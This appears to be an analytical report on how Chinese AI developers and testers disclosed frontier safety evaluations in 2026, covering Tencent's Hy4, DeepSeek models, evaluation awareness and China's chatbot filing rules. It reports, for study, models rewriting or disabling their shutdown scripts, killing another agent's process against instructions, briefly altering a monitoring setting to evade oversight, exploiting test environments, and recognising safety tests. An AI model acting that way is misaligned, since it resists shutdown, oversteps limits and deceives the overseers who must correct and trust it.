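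The model card for the preview has sections on architecture, benchmarks, deployment and known limitations, but none on safety. The two limitations Tencent singled out are that the model reasons too long on complex tasks and checks its own work too much. Tencent wrote that it "would rather ship early and hear what breaks".

That is a reasonable way to find out that a model is slow, but it is too late to find out that a model helps with cyberattacks once people have copies. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, at one point showed 2,123 downloads of the preview in the previous month. Other sites also host the preview.

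Tencent disclosed much more about the preview's abilities. It had 163 internal experts rate answers to 203 engineering tasks without knowing which model had written them. The preview scored 2.99 on average, against 2.92 for GLM-5.3. It also scored 92.3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions that includes biology. A high score is a reason to run a biological risk test but can't replace one, because answering exam questions is quite different from helping a novice in a laboratory.

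In its announcement, Tencent also described what it called an early-stage recursive self-improvement loop. The preview model proposed changes to training methods, ran experiments and used the results in the next round. It also increased the throughput of its own inference system, the software that runs the finished model, by 31.8%.

Tencent presented this as an achievement, and it is one, but it is also close to the "uncontrolled AI research and development" that Shanghai AI Lab treats as a frontier risk. The 31.8% figure measures how useful the model was, not whether it stayed within its instructions or whether Tencent's staff could follow and reverse its changes.

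### The Hy4 system card

Tencent launched the full Hy4 on 4 November. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) called it an open-source model that day, but Tencent hadn't yet released the weights. In its press release, Tencent promised the weights and system cards "in the coming days". It released both on 20 November, according to *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

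The card was published in time for people to read it before deciding whether to download Hy4, but 16 days after people began using the model through Tencent's own products and outside services such as OpenRouter. *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model* (Dotson, 2026) reported at launch that the model was available through those products and services.

The 81-page card covers Tencent's evaluation methods, test results and known risks, according to 凤凰网. It also includes the independent tests that Thorbecke mentioned. The preview had the same number of parameters but no safety section.

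Thorbecke and 凤凰网 mainly report that the card exists. Neither names the outside testers or repeats any cyber, biological or loss-of-control scores. Their accounts are good evidence that Tencent published results, but don't show whether the results were reassuring.

It is also unclear how independent the testing of Hy4 was, because Thorbecke doesn't report the terms. Concordia AI did disclose its terms for testing a DeepSeek model that month. The outside testers would add much less if Tencent chose the tests or could remove a bad result.

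Tencent's claim to be first is narrow but plausible. Concordia AI published its DeepSeek report on 26 November, six days after Tencent's card, and DeepSeek didn't write that report.

凤凰网 relayed Tencent's less convincing claim that, with this card, it was continuing its habit of disclosing safety evaluations when it releases a model. The preview's model card doesn't fit that description, and SemiAnalysis had found a published safety result for only one Tencent release up to mid-September. Tencent may have meant that release, or Hy4 flash, a smaller model whose weights it released shortly before Hy4's.

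### Which Hy4 did the testers test?

Tencent released several versions of Hy4 on 20 November. 凤凰网 lists the standard model, a compressed version that needs less memory, and the pretrained base model.

The base model matters most for safety. It has learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents, but it hasn't had the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Someone who wants a model without refusals usually has to remove them from the standard version. A base model has few or no refusals to remove, although the user has to train it to be a useful assistant.

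Jailbreak tests on the standard Hy4 therefore don't show how the base model would behave. The most informative test for an open release would be to have experts fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) to be as helpful as possible with dangerous tasks, then measure what it can do. This would be closer to what a determined attacker with the weights would do. Neither press account mentions such a test, or which version the outside testers used.

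### What Tencent left out of the training data

Tencent's most specific safety measure for Hy4 concerns what the model learned. It restricted the cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content, Reuters reported, and filtered out material on three subjects:

- exploit development, or writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw
- reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions from its finished form
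- penetration testing

Unlike guardrails, the gaps that data filtering leaves in Hy4's knowledge carry over to downloaded copies. The evidence for filtering is encouraging but mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on protein models in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Filtering reduced the targeted abilities without much damage to the rest, but the effect didn't necessarily last after fine-tuning. AISI still considers stringent filtering of pretraining data one of the most promising safeguards for open models, because undoing it often takes much more computing power than undoing refusals trained in later. Protein models are smaller and more specialised than Hy4, so the result may not transfer exactly.

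It is also unclear when Tencent applied its filter, because Reuters refers only to "training", which has two main stages. If Tencent filtered the pretraining data, the base model should lack the offensive material too. If it filtered only the examples used in later training, the base model may have learned plenty about exploits from ordinary web pages, and a fairly small amount of further training could bring that knowledge out.

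Even thorough filtering of training data leaves a gap, because Hy4 can learn from what a user shows it. It can take in up to a million tokens of text at once (its context window), enough for several textbooks, and Tencent advertises better search and in-context learning. An attacker could give the model a manual on exploit development that Tencent had filtered out of its training data. This is probably harder than using a model already trained on the subject, but a good test would include it.

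The filter also hinders defenders, because security teams use reverse engineering to understand malware and penetration testing to find weaknesses before criminals do. Tencent promised regular penetration tests under the December 2024 commitments. Material for attack and defence also overlaps. According to the company's press release, Tencent's defensive training data includes proof-of-concept material, and a proof of concept is often a small working exploit that demonstrates a flaw.

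Tencent has said less about biology. In a statement to Reuters, it recognised the risks of advanced cyber and biological capabilities, but the excluded subjects listed in the article all concern cybersecurity. Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, also linked the limits on cybersecurity data to harmful biological research. Limiting cybersecurity data would be an odd way to reduce biological risk, so Chang's sentence may be a merged description of two separate measures.

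The cyber filter is less useful if the August preview was trained on the material that Tencent removed for the November model, because an attacker can download the preview instead. The preview is the same size and had been available for 12 weeks when the Hy4 card came out. Tencent built some of the preview's training data around the work of its in-house experts, and the preview's model card names security experts among them, though their work may have been entirely defensive.

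The preview could at least make the filter easier to evaluate. Tencent, or anyone else with enough computing power, could run the preview and the full Hy4 through the same cyber tests. The comparison would be imperfect because the full Hy4 also had more training. If it still scored well below the preview on offensive tasks while beating it on ordinary programming, that would be decent evidence that the filter had worked.

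### Loss of control in a model that uses computers

Tencent's announcements focus mostly on cybersecurity and biology. Outside accounts give less detail about loss of control than about any other part of the Hy4 card. Thorbecke's phrase "frontier risks" could include loss of control, or could refer only to the two subjects Tencent emphasised.

Hy4 is the first model in Tencent's series that can operate a computer, either through typed commands or through ordinary windows and buttons. These two new features make tests for loss of control more valuable. A model with a tendency to avoid shutdown may be able to change the shutdown script if it has access to a command line, whereas a chatbot can only produce text.

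The other feature extends the self-improvement work. Hy4 used Hyra 2.0, a system that lets an AI agent carry out research, to improve the software for training smaller models of the same design, according to Dotson. Tencent also used Hy4 and Hyra 2.0 to develop two scientific models, one for data on individual cells and the other for physics.

This is still some way from a model building its own successor unsupervised, but the risk begins before release. Useful tests would measure whether Hy4 sabotages an experiment, hides a change or gives itself more access than the task needs. They would be most useful if Tencent ran them before connecting the model to its research system. An 81-page card published after the work was finished could report such tests, but too late to help Tencent decide whether to begin.

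### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's flagship

Reuters reported that Moonshot limited the offensive cyber capabilities of its newest model in October. Thorbecke identified the model as Kimi K3.1 Pro and described those capabilities as reduced. Neither account includes a score or an explanation of the method.

The method matters because a company can lower a cyber score in several ways. It can leave material out of the training data, as Tencent did, or try to remove the knowledge afterwards. It can also teach the model to refuse, which lowers the score in an ordinary test but leaves much of the ability in place.

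As an invented example, suppose two models each solve 40 of 100 offensive cyber tasks before any safety work and 15 afterwards. Testers then fine-tune both to help with attacks. The model trained on filtered data now solves 20 tasks, while the one that had only learned to refuse solves 38. Both companies could truthfully report the same reduction at launch, but an attacker with the weights could reverse almost all of it in the second model by fine-tuning.

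Measuring the reduction in Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber capability would therefore require at least three cyber scores: before the reduction, after it, and after an attempt to reverse it. It would also require a score for ordinary programming, since a company can reduce cyber capability by making a model worse at everything. Moonshot's step may be serious, and it has a commercial cost if customers want help with security work, but the press accounts don't provide enough evidence to tell how much it achieved.

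Alibaba introduced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed, according to Thorbecke. She doesn't describe the guardrails or mention any test of them.

Guardrails make more sense for a closed model because every user has to go through them. Keeping the strongest model closed may matter more for safety than the guardrails do, but it is also a good way to make customers pay for the model. Thorbecke doesn't report whether safety or revenue mattered more to Alibaba.

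### The documents compared

The table covers public documents and press accounts up to 5 December 2026. "Before safeguards" means the model was tested without the developer's filters or other protections.

| Model | Risk areas | Named scores | Tests before safeguards | Outside testers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Harmful content, bias, jailbreaks | Yes | Yes, without service filters | None reported | Eight months after the weights |
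| GLM-5.3 | Cyber or biology, probably not loss of control | Results published; no figures in press accounts | Not reported | Apparently none | By launch, with weights in stages |
| Hy4 preview | None in the model card | Capability scores only | None in the model card | None in the model card | No safety section at release |
| Hy4 | "Frontier risks", with emphasis on cyber and biology | Results published; no figures in press accounts | Not reported | Yes, unnamed in press accounts | 16 days after the service, same day as the weights |
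| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | None in press accounts | Not reported | None reported | Measure reported in October |
| Alibaba's flagship | Not specified | None in press accounts | Not reported | None reported | Measure reported by 1 December |

Of the models in the table, only R1, GLM-5.3 and Hy4 have reported safety measurements. Tencent's data filter, Moonshot's reduction and Alibaba's guardrails are actions that could work well or badly. Tencent also told Reuters that it was committed to "a more responsible approach" to training and release, but nobody could use this statement of intent to check a particular model.

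Under SemiAnalysis's definition, the Hy4 card should count as a result. Based on the available accounts, Moonshot's and Alibaba's announcements would count as safety claims without figures.

Tencent published some reliability figures for Hy4 on the day it launched the service. It reported that in internal tests the hallucination rate fell from 12.95% in the preview to 7.2%, and errors from unsupported assumptions fell from 23.1% to 5.6%. It also had 213 finance professionals compare Hy4 with competitors on 579 tasks. Hy4 scored 3.04, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 2.97, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both scored 2.68.

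These figures show that Tencent can publish a before-and-after comparison and name rival models. The same format would work well for results on cyberattacks or resistance to shutdown. Buyers choosing a model for financial analysis had these scores on 4 November, but readers concerned about the model's more dangerous abilities had to wait until 20 November for the card.

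## Independent Chinese tests of domestic models

Two Beijing groups tested DeepSeek models in the autumn of 2026 and published results under the models' real names. Fangcun AI released its report, which DeepSeek had not requested, on 26 October, nine days after the model came out. Concordia AI followed a month later with a report that DeepSeek paid for. The two groups used similar methods and found some of the same problems, so their reports allow a fairly direct comparison of commissioned and uncommissioned testing.

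### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813

V4 Pro is DeepSeek's flagship model. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a reference page on the model, dates the preview to 24 April 2026 and the 0813 version to 13 August. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and an MIT licence, which lets people use and modify it freely. Few people own a computer that can run it, because even at half a byte per parameter the weights take up about 800 gigabytes. But a cloud company can run it and rent it out, with or without DeepSeek's guardrails.

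The assessment is 84 pages long and covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Of these, 16 measured capabilities, 13 measured behaviour and propensity, and 7 measured resistance to attack. The comparison models were the April version (V4 Pro 0424) and three competitors: Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

According to Concordia AI, DeepSeek paid a fixed fee and had no say over the tests or the findings. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that DeepSeek didn't answer the South China Morning Post's request for comment, so only Concordia AI's account of these terms is public.

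The testers used black-box testing, sending requests to the model through an API and examining its answers and actions. This is a slightly odd choice for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and study or retrain them. Black-box testers can't train a model's refusals out of it, so the results "without guardrails" describe a model that had lost its outer filters and instructions but kept whatever caution DeepSeek had trained into it. An attacker with the weights could remove that caution too, so these results probably understate the risk of misuse.

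**Cyber offence.** V4 Pro 0813 could not complete an attack on a live target alone. Le Monde Informatique reported that this was clearest in complex scenarios that needed a long series of actions. This limits the model for now, but a skilled person can supply the planning it lacks.

The model beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks. Concordia AI thought the model might reduce the knowledge needed for certain dual-use tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful applications), such as troubleshooting laboratory work and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. The tests didn't establish that it could help with every stage of developing a biological weapon. The result is more worrying if the human baselines came from specialists rather than undergraduates.

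V4 Pro 0813 knew a lot of chemistry but was not the strongest model tested in either difficult chemical reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds.

**Manipulation.** The August model was worse at covert manipulation than the April one because its attempts were easier to spot. It also avoided persuading people on harmful topics much more often, though still clearly less often than the other models. Newer models rarely lose an ability by accident, so safety training may have made the August model try less hard. In that case, some of the drop in its capability score would reflect a change in propensity.

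In tests for loss of control, the model showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. It resisted shutdown in some tests.

Concordia AI also checked whether the benchmarks had leaked into the model's training data, and audited its logs for misleading results. The audit found a tendency to skip the intended way of solving a problem by searching for the answer directly or exploiting a weakness in the test environment. Concordia AI found few exact shortcuts of this kind but thought the tendency deserved attention. Such shortcuts can make a model look more capable than it is. They also matter for safety, because a company that gives the model a real task may not want it to exploit weaknesses in the company's systems to finish sooner.

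### The shutdown tests

In the shutdown test, V4 Pro 0813 worked in an environment containing a script that would switch it off once a task was done. Its shutdown results were 40% without guardrails and 12% with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

These are shares of test cases that testers built to provoke the behaviour, so they don't mean that the model would resist 40% of shutdowns in ordinary use. Faisal also pointed out that the public summary omits the number of cases, the prompts and the model's permissions. The number of cases matters a lot for the guarded figure, because 3 cases in 25 and 120 in 1,000 both give 12%, but the margin of error is about six times as wide for the smaller sample.

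Guardrails cut the rate by 70%. Publishing DeepSeek's guardrail instructions alongside V4 Pro's weights would help with accidental loss of control, because a company that downloads the model to process invoices wants to be able to shut it down and would willingly add the instructions if it had them. Publishing them would do little about deliberate misuse, since a criminal has no reason to add a filter that blocks requests about weapons.

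A rate of 12% is still too high for a system that someone needs to be able to stop. The simplest protection is to put the shutdown control where the model can't edit it, which makes the tendency matter less but doesn't remove it.

### Why a less capable model can be riskier to deploy

Concordia AI reports that adaptive attacks lowered scores by 40 to 65 points and that guardrails raised them by 18.2 to 47.3 points. One range can't simply be subtracted from the other, because the area with the largest fall may not be the one with the largest gain. A model that scored 90 before the attacks would score between 25 and 50 after a fall of that size.

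Stan reported that FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier tested V4 Pro and similarly called its built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas.

Yet V4 Pro 0813 had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best models. A calculation with invented numbers shows how a model can be both weaker and more dangerous to deploy. Suppose that 100 people with bad intentions each ask two models for help with something they couldn't do alone.

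- The stronger model would enable 30 of them to succeed if it always cooperated. It cooperates with 5% of them, so on average 1.5 succeed.
- The weaker model would enable only 15 to succeed if it always cooperated. It cooperates with 60%, so nine succeed.

The weaker model does six times as much harm. If the attackers can also download it and train out its remaining refusals, all 15 succeed.

A decent objection, based on the reasoning behind DeepSeek's release tiers, is that V4 Pro adds little to the total danger because an attacker who can download a more capable open model will use that one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which surveys ways to make open models safer, treats it as unclear how much more risk open-weight models create than closed ones.

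The objection is stronger for governments than for companies. A government worried about bioweapons has to consider every available model, and a slightly worse one may change little. But a company that puts V4 Pro into a customer service tool is responsible for what that tool does, even if a criminal could have found a better model elsewhere.

### Fangcun AI's tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017

V4.1 Flash is a different model from V4 Pro. AsiaOne, citing figures from Fangcun AI, reported that V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, in the week after the 1017 version appeared.

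Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of whether the model, when acting as an agent, goes beyond its instructions, evades oversight or influences people improperly. It covered seven models in total, Chinese and foreign, open and closed, according to 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026). DeepSeek gave Fangcun AI no money or special access.

*DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026), a post on a web-hosting company's blog, describes the shutdown test, in which the model answered maths questions in a simulated Linux environment where it could edit the script that would end its session. Instructing the model to allow shutdown cut the rate at which it disabled its shutdown from 39% to 2%.

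Blanco also gave the lower figure more exactly, as 2.56%. This matches one run in 39, though it also matches larger samples, such as two in 78. If it was one in 39, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. That would still be a large drop from 39%, but "almost never" would be too confident.

Fangcun AI tested V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public API, so the right comparison for its 39% depends on whether DeepSeek's guardrails were active there. If they were, the fairer comparison is with Concordia AI's guarded result of 12% for V4 Pro, and V4.1 Flash would look considerably worse. If the public API has no such guardrails, the 39% is about the same as Concordia AI's unguarded 40%.

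Fangcun AI's researchers attributed the shutdown result, and some of the others, to the model's drive to finish its work. In a long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Blanco reported that it also changed a setting to get around monitoring and then changed it back. Someone who checked only the final state of the system would have seen nothing wrong, which is a good argument for logging everything an agent does.

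This explanation fits the drop to 2% quite well. A model trying only to complete its instructions can treat allowing shutdown as one of them, while a model that valued its own survival would still have a reason to resist. But the test can't settle the question, because a model that cared about survival might also comply when told so plainly what the testers wanted. A useful follow-up would be to warn the model after its last question, when it has no work left. If it still disabled the script, the drive to finish would be a poor explanation.

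The results also contain considerable good news, which most headlines left out. 新智元 listed several improvements on earlier V4 models:

- In 109 simulated mental health crises, 99.1% of the conversations included protective behaviour. The share flagged as harmful fell from about 70% in an early V4 model to 20.2%.
- In tests of whether the model pressures users to keep talking, the flagged share fell from 73.64% to 4.55%.
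- In 80 workplace tasks that set performance targets against the rules, the model never broke the rules on its own initiative.

The first pair of figures is less reassuring than it looks. If the two figures cover the same 109 conversations, 108 were protective and 22 were harmful, so at least 21 were both protective and harmful. A chatbot may recommend a crisis line and then say something damaging in the next paragraph. The result of zero in 80 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%, which would matter for an agent that handles thousands of tasks.

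Blanco reported that the model's results were close to those of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. If so, these problems are mostly common to current AI agents, not specific to Chinese models.

### Some of the test dates precede the model

Fangcun AI ran its tests from 4 to 25 October, according to AsiaOne. DeepSeek released the 1017 version to the public on 17 October, 13 days after testing began. Fangcun AI says it had no private access.

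The most likely explanation is that it began with other models. Its comparisons included earlier DeepSeek models, which were already available through the same API. It might also have prepared its tests on the original V4.1 Flash, which vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, dates to 9 September. Alternatively, DeepSeek may have put the new version on its API shortly before announcing it, as companies sometimes do.

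The dates would be a problem if Fangcun AI ran some of the 34 evaluations on the September version and reported them under the October name. vLLM describes the October release as a minor update, so many results would probably be similar for both versions. But one line of instruction had a large effect on shutdown behaviour, and a little extra training could easily have a large effect too. Fangcun AI could resolve the uncertainty by listing the date and exact model version beside each result.

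Even if the innocent explanation is correct, Fangcun AI had only nine days to test the new version, and it published its 87-page report the day after testing ended. That speed was very useful to people deciding whether to adopt the model, but it left little time to read long agent logs for the kinds of error that Concordia AI looked for.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform and the Fudan-linked study

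Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which uses benchmarks, red-teaming and data analysis to assess misuse and loss-of-control risks in frontier models. Concordia AI calls it China's first third-party platform of this kind.

A standing platform has some advantages over a commissioned report, since the developer doesn't choose whether its model is included and regular tests can show whether a company's models are getting safer. But developers know which public benchmarks to expect, and a platform that covers many models can't publish 84 pages on each. An index built from benchmarks would also miss much of what made the V4 Pro assessment informative, such as the comparison of the model with and without guardrails, unless the platform repeated those experiments for every model.

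The platform's findings are therefore most useful for spotting trends and deciding which models need closer examination. The V4 Pro assessment is Concordia AI's most detailed recent result for a single model, but it was commissioned separately and shouldn't count as a finding of the platform.

A Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University also studied loss of control. It tested five leading open-weight models and found that the building blocks of losing human control were already present and measurable, according to Thorbecke. Her column doesn't name the models or give scores.

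"Building blocks" is a modest claim, because a model might be able to copy files, hide an action and make a long plan, yet never combine these abilities to escape human control. The finding is still useful if the laboratory measured each ability separately, because testers could then track how quickly the abilities improve and whether they begin to appear together. Without the scores, readers can't tell whether the five models are close to a dangerous combination or have only the simplest parts of it.

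*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) covers 13 models, including several from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. The Qwen models range from 14 billion to 397 billion parameters, so the researchers could examine whether warning signs of loss of control increase with model size. They also tested three models with reasoning mode on and off. If a model resists oversight only with reasoning mode on, its developer can focus on that feature when investigating the cause.

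*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, scored how well existing tests support loss-of-control scenarios and found only weak support. The reviewers attributed this to immature evaluation methods and warned against reading it as evidence of low risk. That seems right, and the same caution applies to all results in the field, whether reassuring or alarming.

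### When models know they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is one of the main reasons for that weakness. Testers usually measure it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers and counting how often it mentions that the situation may be a test. This method will miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it, and may count a passing remark that did not affect the model's behaviour.

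Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, published a study of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in June 2026. The laboratory's founders, Clement Neo and Miro Pluckebaum, tested the models with scenarios, originally from Anthropic, in which something threatens a model's goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached 60%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%.

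Neo Research linked the rise to the models' greater overall ability. This is a problem for testers, because the models that most need testing will tend to recognise most often when they are being tested.

Constantin wrote that the models also adjusted their behaviour, while Chow wrote only that awareness could allow this. A score of 60% measures how often a model recognised a test, but doesn't show that it acted differently as a result. To show that, testers need to compare its behaviour in similar situations that it does and doesn't recognise as tests.

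By the autumn, Anthropic's scenarios seem to have become a poor test. Fangcun AI found that several models mentioned that they might be in a safety test in almost every run of its Agentic Misalignment benchmark, and Concordia AI found that models often showed awareness of being tested on a benchmark of the same name. The scenarios are public and well known, so descriptions of them may have been in the models' training data.

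Fangcun AI also tried disguising its tests. 新智元 reported that V4.1 Flash-1017 showed awareness of being tested in 77% to 95% of runs when the safety conflict was obvious, and in 25% to 67% when the same kind of task looked like ordinary engineering or research. Private benchmarks usually produced much less awareness than popular public ones. This makes the five evaluations that Fangcun AI built itself especially valuable, although outsiders can't easily check tests with secret questions.

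Models developed outside China also sometimes suspect that they are being tested. 新智元 also cited an audit in which Apollo Research, a British testing group, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suspected an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, up from 27.7% for the previous generation. The OpenAI and DeepSeek percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to determine whether GPT-6 Astra is less aware of being tested than DeepSeek's models.

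How much evaluation awareness weakens a finding depends on the finding.

Signs of test awareness make Concordia AI's 40% shutdown result less reliable, but the direction of the bias is unclear. Faisal reported such signs in 80% of the unguarded runs. If that figure and the 40% cover the same runs, then at least 20% of all runs showed both awareness and resistance. That is at least half of the resisting runs, so awareness didn't stop the model from misbehaving. The real rate may be higher if the model behaved better than usual because it suspected a test, or lower if it treated the script as a harmless puzzle.

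Knowing the rate of resistance among the 20% of runs without signs of awareness would help a lot, because the published totals are consistent with any rate from zero to 100%. Concordia AI treats the result as an early warning rather than a guide to behaviour in real use, which is about as much as the result can support.

Fangcun AI's 39% and 2% are each subject to the same uncertainty, but the gap between them is more reliable. The model probably suspected a test in many runs under both instructions, so suspicion alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The explicit instruction might still have made the test more obvious and so caused part of the drop.

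Evaluation awareness most weakens the evidence of good behaviour. A model that detects a test may follow the rules for that reason, so the perfect result in 80 workplace tasks needs confirmation from disguised or private tests. The improvements in crisis conversations and user retention are somewhat more reliable evidence if the older models detected tests just as often. But awareness has been rising, so part of the apparent progress could come from newer models detecting tests more often.

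Capability results are usually more conclusive when the model succeeds, because a model that fails could have underperformed on purpose. If V4 Pro found and exploited a vulnerability by legitimate means, it has that ability whatever it believed about the situation. Concordia AI searched its logs for refusals, which catches open refusals but might miss a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer.

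The attack results are also fairly reliable. Test awareness would, if anything, be expected to make a model refuse harmful requests more often. V4 Pro's scores still fell sharply, so the possibility of such awareness gives little reason to think its safeguards are stronger than they appeared.

### Does it matter who pays?

| | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 |
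| Money from DeepSeek | Fee fixed in advance | None |
| Access | API, black-box | Public API |
| Evaluations | 36 | 34, five of them built in-house |
| Main subject | Capabilities, behaviour and resistance to attack in five risk areas | Behaviour as an agent |
| Publication after release | About 15 weeks | Nine days |

The usual argument for commissioned testing is that a developer can let a hired tester examine a model before release, study versions with the refusals removed and see internal records. DeepSeek seems to have provided little of this access, since Concordia AI tested through an API and published months after people could download the model. Fangcun AI got much the same access without asking. DeepSeek's money mainly bought a broader and apparently more careful assessment, including tests with and without guardrails.

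The paid report was not flattering, but a fixed fee doesn't remove every incentive to please the developer. Concordia AI might want to be hired again, and other developers will notice how it treats its clients. The developer also chooses which model to submit. By the time the assessment came out, DeepSeek had released the newer and very popular V4.1 Flash, which the commission didn't cover.

Testers not commissioned by a developer can choose which models to test, including ones a developer would prefer them to ignore, but they need another source of funding. 新智元 reports that METR raised about $71 million over six months from foundations and individuals, and none from the companies it evaluates. Chinese groups have no known source of funding on that scale, so working for developers may be the only way for some of them to grow. ByteDance's new safety department, for example, lists promoting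 third-party testing among its staff's duties.

Stan named Fangcun AI and a firm called Alice as the outside testers of Tencent's Hy4, whose system card came out less than a month after Fangcun AI's report on DeepSeek. The statement that DeepSeek provided no funding is therefore not enough to establish Fangcun AI's independence. Tencent competes with DeepSeek but was also reportedly about to invest in it, so it isn't clear whether a tester's relationship with Tencent might bias it for or against DeepSeek. There is no sign that this relationship affected the results, but a full statement of independence would cover a tester's other clients as well as the company whose model it is testing.

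Concordia AI has a similar connection. It worked with Z.ai staff to write a framework for open-weight models, then used Z.ai's GLM 5.3 as one of the comparison models. China's AI safety community is small, so a rule against all such connections would probably leave few qualified testers, and disclosing the connections is more realistic.

Independence also depends on who picks the tests. The American testing centre CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 in advance, so it couldn't drop any that gave inconvenient results. It found that the model did worse on some benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's technical report, including a private test of software engineering. DeepSeek may not have chosen its benchmarks to make the model look good, but they had that effect. Concordia AI and Fangcun AI could guard against the same suspicion by publishing their list of tests before they start.

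Tencent's arrangement had the best timing of these. Stan reported that outside testers evaluated Hy4 before release, when a bad result could still have stopped Tencent from publishing the weights.

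## What regulators receive and the public does not see

Outside testing like the testing Tencent arranged for Hy4 is voluntary, but the content safety test for public chatbots is compulsory. Chatbot providers must send the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The public normally learns only that the chatbot passed.

### How a chatbot gets registered

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require companies to file services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots open to the general public. The Measures don't apply to models that a company keeps for research or internal use.

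A company that wants to launch a chatbot based on its own model starts by assessing itself. Its main guide is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but the Standardization Administration wrote it to support filing and testing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get approval. Much of the method comes from a February 2024 document by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated that document.

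The company has to prepare three sets of questions. The main set is meant to draw out bad answers across 31 risks, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and leaking trade secrets. The second contains requests the model should refuse. The third contains questions on sensitive subjects that the model should answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything about history or religion.

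Most of the figures below come from a summary of the standard on Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website. The pass marks in the first and last rows come from the 2024 document.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question set | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
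| Requests the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The 90% pass mark is fairly lenient. If the company spread its 1,000 questions evenly over the 31 risks, about 32 for each, the chatbot could give an unacceptable answer to every question on three risks and still pass.

The company then sends the CAC's provincial office a file containing the self-assessment report, the test questions, the list of blocked keywords, the instructions for the people who labelled the training data, and the user agreement. The provincial office reviews the file and forwards it to the national CAC. Officials can also test the chatbot with their own questions, so they don't have to rely only on the company's scores.

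A company that builds an app on another company's filed model only needs to register with its local regulator. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 services had completed the full filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them during that year. Local regulators had registered another 435 apps or functions.

### What the public notice shows

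The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed filing. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records one such list, published on 11 November 2025 and covering September and October. An entry identifies the service, the company, its province and the filing.

The public can't see the score, so a chatbot that barely passed with 90% looks the same as one that scored 99.9%. They also can't see what officials asked the chatbot, or how many times the company had to fix the model and try again. Services that failed, or whose developers gave up, don't appear.

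The list also doesn't reliably show which model a service was using on a given day, because developers update their chatbots often and tend to keep the brand name. Someone who downloads a new open-weight version can't assume the regulator tested those weights just because a chatbot of the same name is on the list.

The Interim Measures require the officials and institutions involved in assessments to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, which restricts what they can release from the file. The Measures don't stop a company from publishing its own scores. A developer could publish its refusal rate on launch day, for example, without revealing any test questions. Judging by the SemiAnalysis count, developers rarely do this.

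### Does any rule require a dangerous-capability evaluation?

As of 5 December 2026, the filings that regulators receive apparently do not include frontier safety evaluations. The filing tests mainly cover content safety, with some checks on training data. The set of requests that a model should refuse comes closest to frontier safety, because it can include questions about terrorism or violence, but it tests whether the model refuses, not what the model can do.

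The pass mark also suits ordinary content better than weapons. If a model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time and each rewording has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). An occasional offensive joke is tolerable in a useful chatbot, but one good answer about a pathogen might be all an attacker needs.

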